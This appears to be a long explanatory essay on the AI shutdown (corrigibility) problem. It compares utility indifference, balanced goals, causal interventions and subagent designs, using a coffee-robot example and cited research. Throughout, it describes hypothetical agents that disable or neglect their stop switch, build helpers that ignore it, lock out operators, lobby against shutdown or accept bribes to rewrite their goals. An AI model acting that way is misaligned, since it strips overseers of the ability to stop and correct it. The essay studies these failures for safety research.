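Compensation has a drawback when the robot cares less about the cat. Suppose that treading on the cat lowers the robot's utility by 0.15. Without compensation and with a reliable operator, the robot walks round the cat, because that is worth 0.8, while disabling the switch and going straight on is worth 0.75. With compensation, heading for the cat and being stopped is worth 0.85, so the robot does that and gives up on the coffee. It had walked round because being stopped would have lost it the coffee, and compensation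 makes up for that loss.

Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's method to their model and proved that the resulting agent shuts down after someone presses the button. They also proved that, before a press, the agent will not give up any progress toward its normal goal to make a press more or less likely. It chooses as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, even though it still predicts correctly what the operator will do. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief". Holtman cautions that "as if" is not quite accurate, because the agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of the press, which affects its choices in some unusual cases.

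A robot compensated for being switched off may be indifferent to whether its button is pressed, but still tamper with the button if doing so helps with its task. In one of Holtman's simulations, a compensated agent could press or disable its button, and doing either affected car production in that step. If production fell by 1 per cent, the agent left the button alone. If production stayed the same, it might press the button, disable it or leave it alone. If production rose by 1 per cent, it always pressed or disabled the button. Compensation therefore doesn't stop a coffee robot from dismantling its switch if it has a use for the parts.

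Holtman proposes making interference use up resources. The agent could pursue its normal goal only while it receives signed permission messages from a control centre, and treat silence as a button press. To disable such a button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre, and either would divert effort from making cars.

### A switch that nobody maintains

A compensated robot has no reason to damage its switch or to look after it. Suppose the robot that wants only coffee sets off with its switch already broken, and mending it would lower its score by 0.05. If the robot ignores the fault, it walks over the cat and scores 1. If it mends the switch and heads for the cat, the operator stops it and the bonus brings its total to 0.95. The robot therefore leaves the switch broken and hits the cat.

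The same reasoning applies to stopping safely. Suppose the robot topples over whenever the power goes off, unless it has fitted a brake, which lowers its score by 0.01. The shutdown goal scores an upright stop at 0 and a fall at −5. This penalty gives the robot no reason to fit the brake, because Armstrong's formula subtracts whatever the robot expects from the press, so when that expectation drops by 5, the bonus rises by 5. The robot gets 1 without the brake and 0.99 with it, whether or not anyone presses the button.

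Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It won't spend even a moment's computing time on making the machines halt when someone presses the button. They prove that this holds however small the inconvenience and however badly the result scores under the shutdown goal. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes a fleet of drones that fall out of the sky because landing them safely would have needed some preparation. This behaviour violates the requirement that any agents the agent builds must also obey the button. Soares and colleagues thought this the harder of their two objections to fix, because the offsetting compensation is central to the method.

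Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopaedia article on the method, credits the objection to Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein and traces it to the minus sign in front of the shutdown goal. It concludes that an AI able to rewrite itself would not keep its shutdown function, because a larger bonus would offset the damage from losing it. Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to stay indifferent unless it had a special reason not to, though he warned that this wasn't guaranteed. Both could be right, because an agent can stay indifferent to the button press while losing the ability to respond to it.

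Holtman attributes part of the problem to the model. In the 2015 paper, the agent's goal is outside the modeled world, where nothing can alter it. Holtman puts the goal inside that world, so that the agent can rewrite it, and calculates the bonus at the moment of the press. The formula subtracts what an agent with an intact shutdown goal would achieve after the press. If the agent has corrupted its shutdown goal by then, it will achieve less than the formula subtracts and lose the difference. So it has a reason to keep the goal intact, as long as there is some chance of a press.

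That protects the shutdown goal but not the equipment the agent needs to carry it out. If the brake is missing, even an agent with an intact shutdown goal will fall over, so the formula subtracts less and the bonus rises as before. In Holtman's simulation, an outside process will destroy the factory's ability to make electric cars, which it will need after the press. The agent could prevent this by giving up one car, but it doesn't. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any step in which a shutdown agent could no longer achieve some minimum, the agent gives up the car. The coffee robot would likewise mend its switch if the penalty for reaching the halfway point with a broken one were more than 0.05. But the designer would have to define a working switch, and a penalty only covers the equipment that somebody thought to include.

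A large enough offer can also get the agent to change its own goal. Holtman lets a visitor offer extra petrol cars if the agent deletes the correction from its goal. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying against the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the goal, it refuses until the offer passes 5,000.

While trying to prove the design safe, Holtman found another fault. The bonus depends on what a pure shutdown agent would achieve, so the agent gains by making that hypothetical agent do badly. It builds a device that inspects the agent's goal and sabotages electric car production if it finds the pure shutdown goal. The device never goes off, because the actual agent has the combined goal, but it lowers the figure that the formula subtracts. The agent then lobbies for an earlier press of the stop button to collect the inflated bonus sooner.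 Holtman fixes this by doing the hypothetical calculation with the agent's visible goal unchanged, so that the device has nothing to detect.

### Bets against the press

A compensated robot plans as if nobody will press the button, so it will also bet that nobody will. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain this with a coin. If an agent receives the same reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it bet, it loses nothing by betting wrongly on tails. It will therefore bet on tails at any odds, just as an agent certain of tails would.

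Suppose somebody offers the coffee robot a bet that pays it 0.01 if it reaches the coffee undisturbed and takes 10 from it if the operator stops it. The robot that wants only coffee is about to head for the cat, so it knows it will lose. It accepts anyway, because under Armstrong's formula the bonus for being stopped cancels the loss and adds the winnings it would have had without the press. Its total is then 1.01, compared with 1 if it had declined the bet. Anyone who understands the robot's goal can make the same offer on every trip with a cat, and the owner will pay each time.

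An investment can also be a bet of this kind. Holtman's factory agent can stop work for one step to install equipment that doubles its output of petrol cars. In one run it does this just before the button press, which it predicts exactly, and never builds a car with the new equipment. It invests anyway because it calculates its bonus as if petrol production will continue. A compensated agent doesn't plan for the press the way a company would plan for an expected change in the law, and Holtman counts the resulting waste as a drawback of the method.

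### News that arrives on the way

The two outcomes can also stop being equally valuable while the robot is moving. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives a casino example. An attendant secretly tosses a coin and puts $100 in a blue box if it lands heads, or nothing if it lands tails. The player will get the blue box unless somebody presses a button within five minutes, and a red box if somebody does. The blue box is worth $50 on average, so the attendant puts $50 in the red box to make the player indifferent. Then he uncovers the coin. The player should now press the button at once if the coin shows tails, or keep everyone away from the button if it shows heads.

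Suppose the coffee machine works on half of all days. On a clear floor, the coffee robot's errand is worth 0.5 on average, and the designer fixes the bonus at 0.5 before the robot leaves the kitchen. If the robot learns on the way that the machine is broken, carrying on is worth nothing and getting the switch pressed is worth 0.4. If it learns that the machine is working, it would lose 0.5 from a mistaken press, so it disables the switch if it expects mistaken presses on more than a fifth of trips.

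*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post that reprints arguments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that balancing the payoffs works only for a moment, because after any setback the AI will want someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues point out that good luck also upsets the balance, since an agent that started out indifferent and then won the lottery would have a new reason to avoid being shut down. Their formula recalculates the bonus to account for such changes.

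The bonus has a different weakness, though, which the casino example doesn't show. It equals the average outcome over the cases in which nobody presses the button, and the agent can influence which cases those are. In the paper's example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, so the average over those cases is 10. The agent now gets 10 after heads and a bonus of 10 after tails, so it builds the arm. The coffee robot could do the same. If it gave up 0.1 to arrange for a press whenever the coffee machine was broken, it would expect 0.9 instead of 0.5.

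Soares and colleagues describe this as an incentive to "manage the news", and worry about agents that take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down unless they get the best outcome. They suggest that a counterfactual calculation might avoid the problem. Later authors developed causal versions of indifference. *Arbital* describes a cruder scheme with a similar flaw, in which the AI always assumes a 25 per cent chance that the button will be pressed. It would buy a lottery ticket, resolve to press the button if the ticket lost, and value the ticket as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

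Holtman tested the gamble in the car factory. The agent could build the arm and then bet one step's output, making 20 cars if it won and none if it lost, instead of the usual 10. With the 2015 formula, it took the bet even when its chance of winning was only 30 per cent. With the bonus calculated at the moment of the press, it refused at 40 per cent, was indifferent at 50 and accepted at 60, as would an agent that cared only about the average number of cars. When it accepted, it still built an arm that pressed its own button, but only because the simulation offered no other way to place the bet.

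### Alice, Bob and the radio

A reader commenting on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* described a simple case where it works to calculate the payment when the button is pressed. Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge, and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice is elsewhere in the city with a radio transmitter. If someone presses its button, Bob's receiver signals him to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. The receiver records his location, estimates how long each journey would take from there, and adjusts his pay for the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

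Bob neither gains nor loses from a press at any point on his walk. Heavy traffic worsens his prospects by the same amount whether or not Alice presses, so he has no reason to steal the transmitter. The device doesn't have to calculate his payment on the spot. Bob's contract could list in advance what he will receive for a press at each time and place, or someone could work it out afterwards. The commenter concluded that this fully solves the narrow problem of changing an agent's goal at an arbitrary moment, and wondered why the institute still treated it as open.

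This solves that narrow problem as long as the device and Bob agree on how long the journeys take. Suppose Bob knows a short cut that gets him to the cathedral in 20 minutes, while the device still assumes 30. A press now earns him £10 for nothing, so he has a reason to call Alice and annoy her until she presses. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore stress that indifference methods must use the agent's own model of the world, even where it is wrong. It is hard to check that they do when the agent knows more than its designers.

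The institute also wanted an AI that would keep the goal-switching code when it rewrote itself and install the same button in any robots it built. Bob wouldn't do the equivalent of either. The commenter notes that Bob wouldn't spend even a second on a route that passes near both landmarks, even if a press were likely. By the same logic, he wouldn't buy a new battery for the receiver, and he would send a faster courier who had no radio if he could. The model also makes Bob's second goal easy to define, as a place on a map. Soares and colleagues doubt that shutting down is as easy to define for an agent that has, say, left a building half finished.

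*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a newer version of compensation. An agent on a grid has to cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse requests, it makes a detour to the button. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it loops back over the tile to trigger a request. Hudson instead lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, so it has no reason to go out of its way to prevent them. Each action then receives the value it would have had if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses and maximizes only that score, so it gains nothing by protecting its future.

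With an extra 0.01 for accepting a stop, the coffee robot gets 1.01 for heading straight on and accepting, 1 for heading straight on and refusing, and 0.81 for walking round and accepting. It therefore heads straight for the cat, and the operator stops it. Hudson proves that the change does not reduce performance, but the theorem covers performance only up to the first stop request, so a robot stopped halfway down the corridor without any coffee still counts as having performed perfectly.

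## Balancing two goals so that the switch does not matter

A fixed bonus has to match the errand, and a compensating bonus leaves the robot with no reason to look after its switch. In September 2023, Hobson posted *What is wrong with this "utility switch button problem" approach?*, which proposed a design in which nobody has to choose the bonus because the agent works out how much a shutdown should count relative to a coffee. Steiner replied with the coffee robot example.

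The agent has two goals, and people get one chance to press a button. Their choice permanently determines which goal the agent has. The first goal counts only in outcomes where nobody presses the button, and the second only in outcomes where somebody does.

Steiner first tried to use coffee as the goal whether or not the switch was pressed. A robot that has stopped halfway can't fetch coffee, so this goal always scores zero when the switch is pressed, and he could see no intermediate point at which the robot would be indifferent to the switch. Hobson responded by giving the robot a separate goal for when the switch is pressed, which is to be off. If almost all the transistors in the house are in the robots, "off" can mean that as few transistors as possible change state. He set the shutdown score to one divided by the number of these changes. The count includes helpers, so the score would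 fall if the robot built a second robot and left it running.

This deals with one fault of the compensated robot, which would not give up any score to make its helpers stop. Suppose a helper that keeps running after a press cuts the shutdown score from 1 to 0.5, and connecting the helper to the switch lowers the score by 0.01. If Hobson's robot expects a press, it connects the helper and scores 0.99.

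The transistor count has its own problems. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes an agent that wants to be off and therefore builds a subagent to take over all the matter in the universe, in case some unlikely accident switches the agent on again. The coffee robot has a similar motive, on a smaller scale, to prevent a restart, since restarting it tomorrow would add transistor flips. It could also leave a helper working in the garden, where flips aren't counted, or improve its score by switching off somebody's phone.

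### A point on the frontier

Every policy now has two scores. The coffee score is an average over all outcomes in which the pressed ones count as zero, and the shutdown score is an average in which the unpressed ones count as zero. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of policies that nobody can improve on one score without losing on the other. Random mixtures fill the gaps between the robot's options, because a robot that tosses a fair coin between two policies gets scores halfway between theirs. *A fungibility theorem*, a post about a result of Armstrong's, states this as a formal condition: for any two policies and any proportion, some third policy has the corresponding average on every goal. Given that condition, each policy on the frontier maximises a weighted sum

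(1 − w) × coffee score + w × shutdown score

for some weight w between 0 and 1. When w is 0, only the coffee term can be positive, and when w is 1, only the shutdown term can. Since mixtures allow the policy to change smoothly from one extreme to the other, Hobson reasoned that the two terms must be equal somewhere in between. His agent adopts the policy, or the mixture of policies, at that point.

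Bargaining theorists had already studied this point. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two bargainers should settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. *The Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2023) recounts Lloyd Shapley's 1969 result that, if the two bargainers' utilities are suitably rescaled, Nash's agreement both maximises their sum and makes them equal. Those are Hobson's two conditions, so his robot acts as if it were carrying out a Nash bargain between one party that wants coffee and another that wants shutdown.

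The comparison is useful because changing the units of either utility doesn't change Nash's agreement, so a designer doesn't need to know how many transistor flips a coffee is worth. A robot on an errand worth ten coffees would arrive at a different w.

### The six options as pairs of scores

The formulas are missing from the archived copies of the thread, so the scores below are a reconstruction. The reconstruction uses the standard payoffs, gives a clean shutdown a value of 1, and subtracts the robot's costs from whichever score counts. It fits the surviving wording and gives the result Hobson reported. With a cat on the path, the scores are as follows.

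| Switch | Path | Coffee score | Shutdown score |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | avoid | 0.8 | 0 |
| leave | hit | 0 | 1 |
| prevent | avoid | 0.7 | 0 |
| prevent | hit | 0.9 | 0 |
| press | avoid | 0 | 0.7 |
| press | hit | 0 | 0.9 |

Only "prevent and hit" and "leave and hit" are on the frontier. The designer's choice, "leave and avoid", has the same shutdown score as "prevent and hit" and a lower coffee score, so no weight would make the robot prefer it. Hobson found the same two options and thought his rule would pick between them at random.

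Setting the two options equal gives 0.9 × (1 − w) = w, so the weight w is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. Both options are then worth 0.474, and "leave and avoid" is worth 0.421. Any mixture of the two is also worth 0.474, but the coffee term equals the shutdown term only when the robot chooses between them with equal probability. It then disables its switch and treads on the cat on half the trips with a cat, and heads for the cat and lets the operator stop it on the other half.

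The even odds, but not the two options, depend on how one reads the two scores. If each score is averaged over only the trips on which it counts, every mixture scores 0.9 and 1, so the rule doesn't determine the odds.

The weight acts as a bonus for shutdown. At w = 0.474, a clean shutdown is worth nine tenths of a coffee, the same as a bonus of 0.9 whenever the switch stops the robot. The robot with a fixed bonus changed from disabling its switch to heading for the cat at that same value. Hobson's rule gives this threshold without any tuning, but the robot behaves badly on both sides of it.

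### Whether the robot ever pays

Hobson claimed that his agent would never give up any utility to set the button one way or the other. He argued that an agent would do so only if it preferred one setting, and at the balancing point it has no preference. A policy that gives up utility to set the button should therefore do worse than an otherwise identical policy that doesn't.

Thornley's theorem, which Thorstad restates, doesn't settle this, because it covers only agents that have a preference about the button. But one of Thornley's conditions lends the claim some support. Under this condition, an agent that is indifferent between two prospects is also indifferent to moving probability from one to the other, so it would lose by giving up anything to make the move.

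But the coffee robot disables its switch on half its trips with a cat, and it gives up 0.1 each time. If it left the switch working and changed nothing else, it would head for the cat, the operator would stop it, and the result would be worth 0.474, exactly what it gets by giving up the 0.1 to disable the switch.

The rule mistakenly balances a shutdown with no deduction against a coffee whose value has already been reduced by the deduction for disabling the switch. At the same weight, a coffee without that deduction is worth 0.526. The robot therefore still prefers that nobody press the button, by a margin of 0.053, which equals the deduction for disabling the switch.

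Soares and colleagues balanced the two goals before counting any such costs. In the simplest version of their model, they suggest setting the reward for shutting down equal to the most the agent could achieve if nobody pressed the button. For the coffee robot that reward is 1, so it behaves like the compensated robot that wants only coffee. It has no reason to tamper, as Hobson wanted, but it heads for every cat and gets stopped.

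It isn't obvious that a designer should want a robot that never gives anything up to affect the switch. A robot that cares only about coffee gives up 0.2 to avoid a press when it walks round the cat. Soares and colleagues make a similar concession about their first theorem. They accept that an action may be innocent even if it sets back the agent's goal and makes a press less likely. For instance, the agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, and the programmers might find this reassuring. If we consider only how much the robot gives up and how the odds of a press change, the detour looks much like sabotage, except that the robot gives up more for the detour.

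### Adding concern for the cat

If treading on the cat lowers the coffee score by 0.5, the score for "prevent and hit" drops from 0.9 to 0.4. "Leave and avoid" now has the best coffee score, so it joins "leave and hit" on the frontier. The weight on shutdown becomes 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and the odds are even again.

This robot never touches its switch on a trip with a cat. On half of those trips it does what the designer wants, and on the other half it walks towards the cat to be stopped. Without the shutdown goal, and with a reliable operator, the same robot would have walked round the cat every time and brought the coffee. The extra goal makes the robot less useful, and also less safe if the operator sometimes misses a press. For example, if the operator misses one press in twenty, the robot treads on the cat on about one in forty of these trips.

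Soares and colleagues give a general reason to distrust designs of this kind. In arguing against penalties for deception and manipulation, they compared such penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread, to compete with its heating coil. Hobson's robot is much like that toaster, since it has two competing goals, to get coffee and to be off.

### A hundred trips

The calculations so far cover only a trip with a cat. Hobson's rule applies to complete policies, which also specify what the robot does when the floor is clear. In that case, the robot can leave the switch alone and go straight on, for a coffee score of 1, or press its own switch, for a shutdown score of 0.9.

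Nobody in the thread worked out what happens when the two kinds of trip are combined. The table shows the combined results for the robot that wants only coffee when nobody presses, assuming it can see the floor before it acts. Each row covers 100 trips, with counts rounded to whole trips.

| Trips with a cat | Heads for the cat and is stopped | Presses its own switch on a clear floor | Disables the switch and treads on the cat |
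|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 52 | 0 | 18 |
| 90 | 51 | 0 | 39 |

In every row, the robot ends up off on about half its trips. It gets its shutdowns first from trips with a cat, where they are easiest to get because the operator presses the switch. If cats are rare, these trips don't supply enough shutdowns to balance the coffee, so the robot also presses its own switch when the corridor is empty. If cats are common, they would cause too many shutdowns, so the robot disables the switch on some trips to make sure it delivers the coffee.

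The claim that the robot never accepts a loss to tamper with its stop button holds in the middle row, and more generally when the chance of a cat is between about 47 and 53 per cent. In that range, the operator's presses happen to balance the two goals closely enough that disabling or pressing the button would lose the robot more than it gains. Outside that range, the robot accepts the loss and tampers with the button.

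A designer might try to stop the robot from being off too often by giving coffee more weight. Wentworth's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which divides an agent into two parts that negotiate over what to do, suggests giving the part without the shutdown goal most of the bargaining power. Suppose the designer of the coffee robot requires the coffee term to be nine times the shutdown term. With cats on 30 trips in 100, the robot no longer presses its own switch. But it is also harder to stop, since it lets the operator do so on only 11 of those 30 trips. On the other 19, it disables the switch and treads on the cat.

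### The coin and the button

Like the compensated agent that manages the news, an agent with two balanced goals may gain by choosing which outcomes go with a button press. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal gave an example with three equally likely futures. Somebody presses the button in the first and nobody does in the second, and both futures are worth 0 to each goal. In the third, the AI gains control of the button and wins a lottery that somebody else entered it in. The win is worth 6 to its paperclip goal and −6 to its shutdown goal, because a rich AI is harder to shut down.

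Suppose each goal's score is an average over the futures in which that goal counts. If the AI presses the button after winning, the paperclip goal averages 0 over the unpressed futures and the shutdown goal averages −3 over the pressed ones. If it keeps the button unpressed, the averages are 3 and 0. Both averages are higher when the AI stays on in the future where it is hardest to stop, so adjusting the weights between the goals can't help. Wentworth's own design avoids the problem by replacing these averages with a causal calculation.

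Hobson's scores, which average over all futures, have the same fault. The scores must be positive, so one adds 6 to every shutdown value. Keeping the button unpressed after a win then raises the paperclip score from 0 to 2 and leaves the shutdown score at 2.

Hobson's own counterexample is simpler, and it persuaded him to give up the approach. There is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the button, and the AI has a bet that pays in paperclips or staples depending on a coin flip. Suppose, for illustration, that heads pays one unit of paperclips and tails one unit of staples, and that the AI's goal is paperclips if nobody presses the button and staples if somebody does. The AI can build a device that makes the coin depend on the button or, in another version, one that makes the button depend on the coin.

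| | No device | The button sets the coin | The coin sets the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pressed, heads | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Not pressed, tails | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Pressed, heads | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Pressed, tails | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Paperclip score | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Staple score | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the button sets the coin, people choose between paperclips and staples, and the AI serves them well by making the bet pay out in whichever they chose. When the coin sets the button, the AI has taken that choice away from them. Yet the last two columns are identical, and the chance of a press is a half in all three columns, so an inspector who only counted presses could not tell the cases apart.

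The coffee robot could face the same two options with the coffee machine that works on only half of all days. One device would start the machine once the robot had safely passed the halfway point, which would be a convenience, and the other would press the robot's switch whenever the machine was broken, which would be tampering. If the operator would otherwise press the switch on half the trips at random, either device doubles the coffee score from 0.25 to 0.5 and leaves the shutdown score unchanged.

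No choice of weight can make the rule treat the two devices differently, because it uses only actions, probabilities and utilities, which are the same for both. In a note added to his reply to Steiner, Hobson called the whole approach "irreparably flawed". He wrote that a design has to use the arrow of time and the structure of cause and effect to treat the two cases differently. His earlier *Stop buttons and causal graphs* had done this, but the resulting agent bets wrongly on whether anyone will press the button.

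## Telling causes from correlations

Hobson's balanced robot could not tell a device that served the operator's choice from one that replaced it, because both led to the same outcomes equally often. The devices differ in what causes what. A *causal graph* shows this with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the coffee story, arrows run from the robot's path to the operator's press, from the press to whether the robot stops, and from there to the coffee.

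"If nobody presses" can mean two things in the graph. *Conditioning* means looking only at the trips on which nobody happened to press the button. *Intervening* means deleting every arrow into the press, setting it to "not pressed", and working out the effects along the remaining arrows.

Suppose the coffee machine works on half of all days, and a device presses the robot's switch whenever the machine is broken. The machine always works on trips without a press, so conditioning on no press makes the device appear to double the value of the errand from 0.5 to 1. Under the intervention, the device no longer affects the press, the machine still works half the time, and the errand is still worth 0.5. The robot would therefore give up nothing to build the device. The harmless device, which starts the machine once the robot has safely passed the halfway point, keeps its full value of 1 because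 the press affects the device, rather than the device affecting the press. Wentworth described the aim similarly in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, writing that the agent should not cause switches between pressed and unpressed outcomes, even if both stay as frequent as before.

### The broken circuit breaker

Hobson's earlier design applied causal interventions to Yudkowsky's cauldron example, in which the AI can press its own stop button, break the button and then fill the cauldron, or just fill the cauldron. If the designer cuts the causal arrows into the button and fixes it at "not pressed", the AI just fills the cauldron.

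Hobson then added a tripped circuit breaker, so the button won't work until the AI repairs it. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 1 if nobody presses the button, stopping is worth 1 if somebody does, and each extra job subtracts 0.1. While the circuit is dead, pressing the button neither stops the AI nor gives it any information.

| Action | Button fixed at "not pressed" | Button fixed at fifty-fifty |
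|---|---|---|
| fill | 1 | 0.5 |
| repair the circuit breaker, then fill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| break the button, then fill | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| press the button, then fill if still running | 0.9 | 0.4 |

An AI that plans as if nobody will press the button skips the repair because it would waste time. If the designer instead has the AI plan as if the button has a fixed, even chance of being up or down, it makes the repair, because half of what it cares about depends on a press getting through. It has no reason to break or press the button, since in its model neither would change whether the button is down.

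The AI is also careless about the button. It reacts only to a press, not to a hand moving towards the button. The AI won't walk round a button left on the floor.

In the coffee story, when the cat is on the path, a robot built this way scores 1 for a clean stop if somebody presses the button, and the usual penalties apply.

| Switch | Path | If nobody presses | If somebody presses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
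| leave | avoid | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| leave | hit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| prevent | avoid | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| prevent | hit | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| press | avoid | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| press | hit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The robot picks "leave and hit", and the operator stops it before it reaches the cat. Changing the odds would not help, because "leave and hit" scores highest in both columns. The compensated robot had the same fault, but this one keeps its switch working. If the switch is broken and repairing it lowers the robot's score by 0.05, heading for the cat scores 0.95 with the repair and 0.5 without it.

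However, the robot walks round the cat only if treading on it would lose the robot more than 0.4, compared with 0.1 for an unmodified robot and 0.2 for a compensated one. The threshold is higher because the robot expects to do the harm only in the half of cases where nobody presses the button.

Hobson later marked the design obsolete because it makes bad side bets on whether anyone will press the button. Suppose the robot is heading for a cat in full view of a reliable operator. A stranger offers to pay the robot 2 if it gets past the halfway point and take 1 if the operator stops it. The robot plans as if the two outcomes were equally likely, so it values the bet at 0.5 and accepts, then loses 1 when the operator presses the button. On a clear floor, the stranger can offer the reverse bet and win again.

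### Ignoring one channel

A commenter told Hobson that Jessica Taylor, then working on similar problems, had already published the idea along with its faults. She had also tried taking the odds of a press from the agent's own behaviour, where Hobson simply set them at a half. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* credits the original idea to Chris Olah and formalises it this way. Let d be the agent's actual policy, possibly a random mixture of actions, and d′ any alternative. The score of d′ is

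v(d′) = the average utility when d sets the odds of a press and d′ sets everything else

The agent's current policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher under the probabilities that the current policy produces. Such a policy always exists, for much the same reason that every finite game has an equilibrium.

Taylor's example has four actions. If nobody presses the button, the AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If somebody does, its utility is highest if it shuts down smoothly.

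| Action | What happens to the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut down at once | nobody presses | 0 | 10 |
| press the button, then shut down | the AI presses | 0 | 5 |
| make 10 paperclips | humans press | 10 | 0 |
| destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | nobody can press | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the AI makes 10 paperclips, that leads to a press, in which case it would rather have shut down at once. If it shuts down at once, the button isn't pressed, and then it would rather have made paperclips. The only solution is to choose between those two actions by tossing a fair coin. The button is then pressed half the time, both actions score 5, and the two forms of tampering score 4.5 and 2.5.

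The AI leaves the button alone, as the designer wanted. But it calculates a score of 5 by treating the press as independent of what it does. In fact, it shuts down whenever nobody presses the button and makes paperclips whenever somebody does, so it gets 0 every time by its own scoring.

A longer version has ten steps, and humans press the button once the AI has made eight paperclips. The AI's score is the number of paperclips it makes if nobody ever presses the button, and otherwise the number of steps it spends switched off. Taylor suggested tossing a coin between stopping after seven paperclips and stopping after eight, which scores 5. A commenter found that, with the same even odds of a press, the AI could score 6 by making eight, looking at the button, and continuing to ten if nobody has pressed it. The discussion then arrived at an AI that sets out to make ten paperclips with probability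 5/9, stopping if it sees a press, and makes none with probability 4/9. It scores 50/9, or about 5.6, by the rule, but actually gets 10/9.

Taylor (2016) gave a cleaner version of the fixed-odds design, and two objections to it, in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. The designer rolls a hidden die. There is a tiny chance that a mechanism holds the button up whatever anyone does, and an equal chance that a mechanism pushes it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The AI has no false beliefs and knows that its button almost certainly works normally, but its utility counts only the two rare cases.

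The AI makes bad bets even though its beliefs are accurate. It bets as if the button's position had nothing to do with whether anyone wants to press it, because that is true in the rare cases that count, and it loses in all the others.

Taylor credits Yudkowsky with the other objection. If the button jams, people who wanted to stop the AI will try something else, such as bombs. The AI's goals cover that case, so it will prepare for it, perhaps by manipulating people into giving up.

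Suppose the coffee operator would run into the corridor and grab the robot if the switch jammed, and that the robot can lock the door beforehand, which reduces the value of its outcome by 0.1. With the door unlocked, heading for the cat is worth 0 if the switch jams and 1 if the switch goes down by itself, or 0.5 on average. Heading for the cat after locking the door is worth 0.9, and walking round is worth 0.8. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone and locks the door, so removing its motive to tamper with the switch has given it a motive to block the operator, who is the backup safeguard.

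### Whether anyone tries to press

A robot that treats the press as settled also has no reason to help the operator reach the switch. If a trolley blocks the way and moving it costs 0.05, Hobson's robot leaves it there. In *Stop button*, a user of the forum LessWrong who goes by tailcalled moved the intervention one step back, from whether anybody presses to whether any human tries to. The AI maximises

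B (when a human tries to press) + V (when no human tries to press)

B is 1 if the button goes down and the AI shuts down, and V is the AI's ordinary goal. Every step between an attempt to press the button and the shutdown now matters to the AI. The coffee robot moves the trolley, because otherwise an attempt would fail and B would be 0. It still heads for the cat, which gives it the full 1 from both terms.

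The post lists several faults in its own proposal. The AI may build an elaborate system to watch people for signs that they want to press the button, so that it can press it for them. It has no reason to connect the button to machines it has built. It has a reason to keep people alive, because dead people can't try to press the button, but it might keep them alive in terrible conditions. And because it treats people's wish to stop it as beyond its influence, the threat of being stopped doesn't deter it from behaving badly.

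One commenter asked tailcalled what the AI would do in the real world, where no intervention fixes what people want. If it did something alarming and people rushed to stop it, it might conclude that its own conduct had caused their wish and that its goal doesn't refer to wishes of that kind, and so lock the door. tailcalled replied that training would rule this out. The AI would practise in simulations that at some point make people try to stop it, including after it has done something alarming, and it would lose points for locking the door.

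The commenter answered that a capable AI would notice after its release that people's wishes do respond to its behaviour. Its training would never have covered that situation, so good behaviour in training would guarantee little. tailcalled admitted underestimating this, but thought the AI would usually shut down before it could stray far. That seems optimistic to me as a general defence, since the AI might need only a moment to notice the difference.

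The commenter eventually reduced the proposal to an AI that is certain its behaviour has no effect on whether people want to shut it down. Such an AI sees no benefit in deceiving them about its aims, which the commenter counted as progress. But anyone could win money from it by betting that people will want to stop it as soon as it acts frighteningly. In tailcalled's example, the AI would immediately accept an offer of $100,000 to do something very unsafe on condition that nobody shuts it down. tailcalled also found a loophole that needs no bets. The AI could arrange to restart after shutting down, collect B, and then pursue V without worrying about the button.

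### Two subagents with opposite certainties

Wentworth and David Lorell proposed an AI with two subagents. One has the ordinary goal and plans under the intervention "not pressed", while the other has the shutdown goal and plans under the intervention "pressed". If either vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action instead.

Before anyone touches the button, the subagents make an agreement. The ordinary subagent promises to hand over all control if somebody presses the button, and it expects to lose nothing by this because it is certain nobody will. The shutdown subagent is certain somebody will, so it promises to hand over all control if nobody does. Once the button's state is known, the subagent that was right takes over. Neither will give up anything to influence the button, because each is already certain of its state.

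The veto also prevents the agent from building a helper that ignores the button. If the ordinary subagent proposes one, the shutdown subagent refuses, because it expects a press and sees that the helper would keep running. The compensated agent had no such objection to building one.

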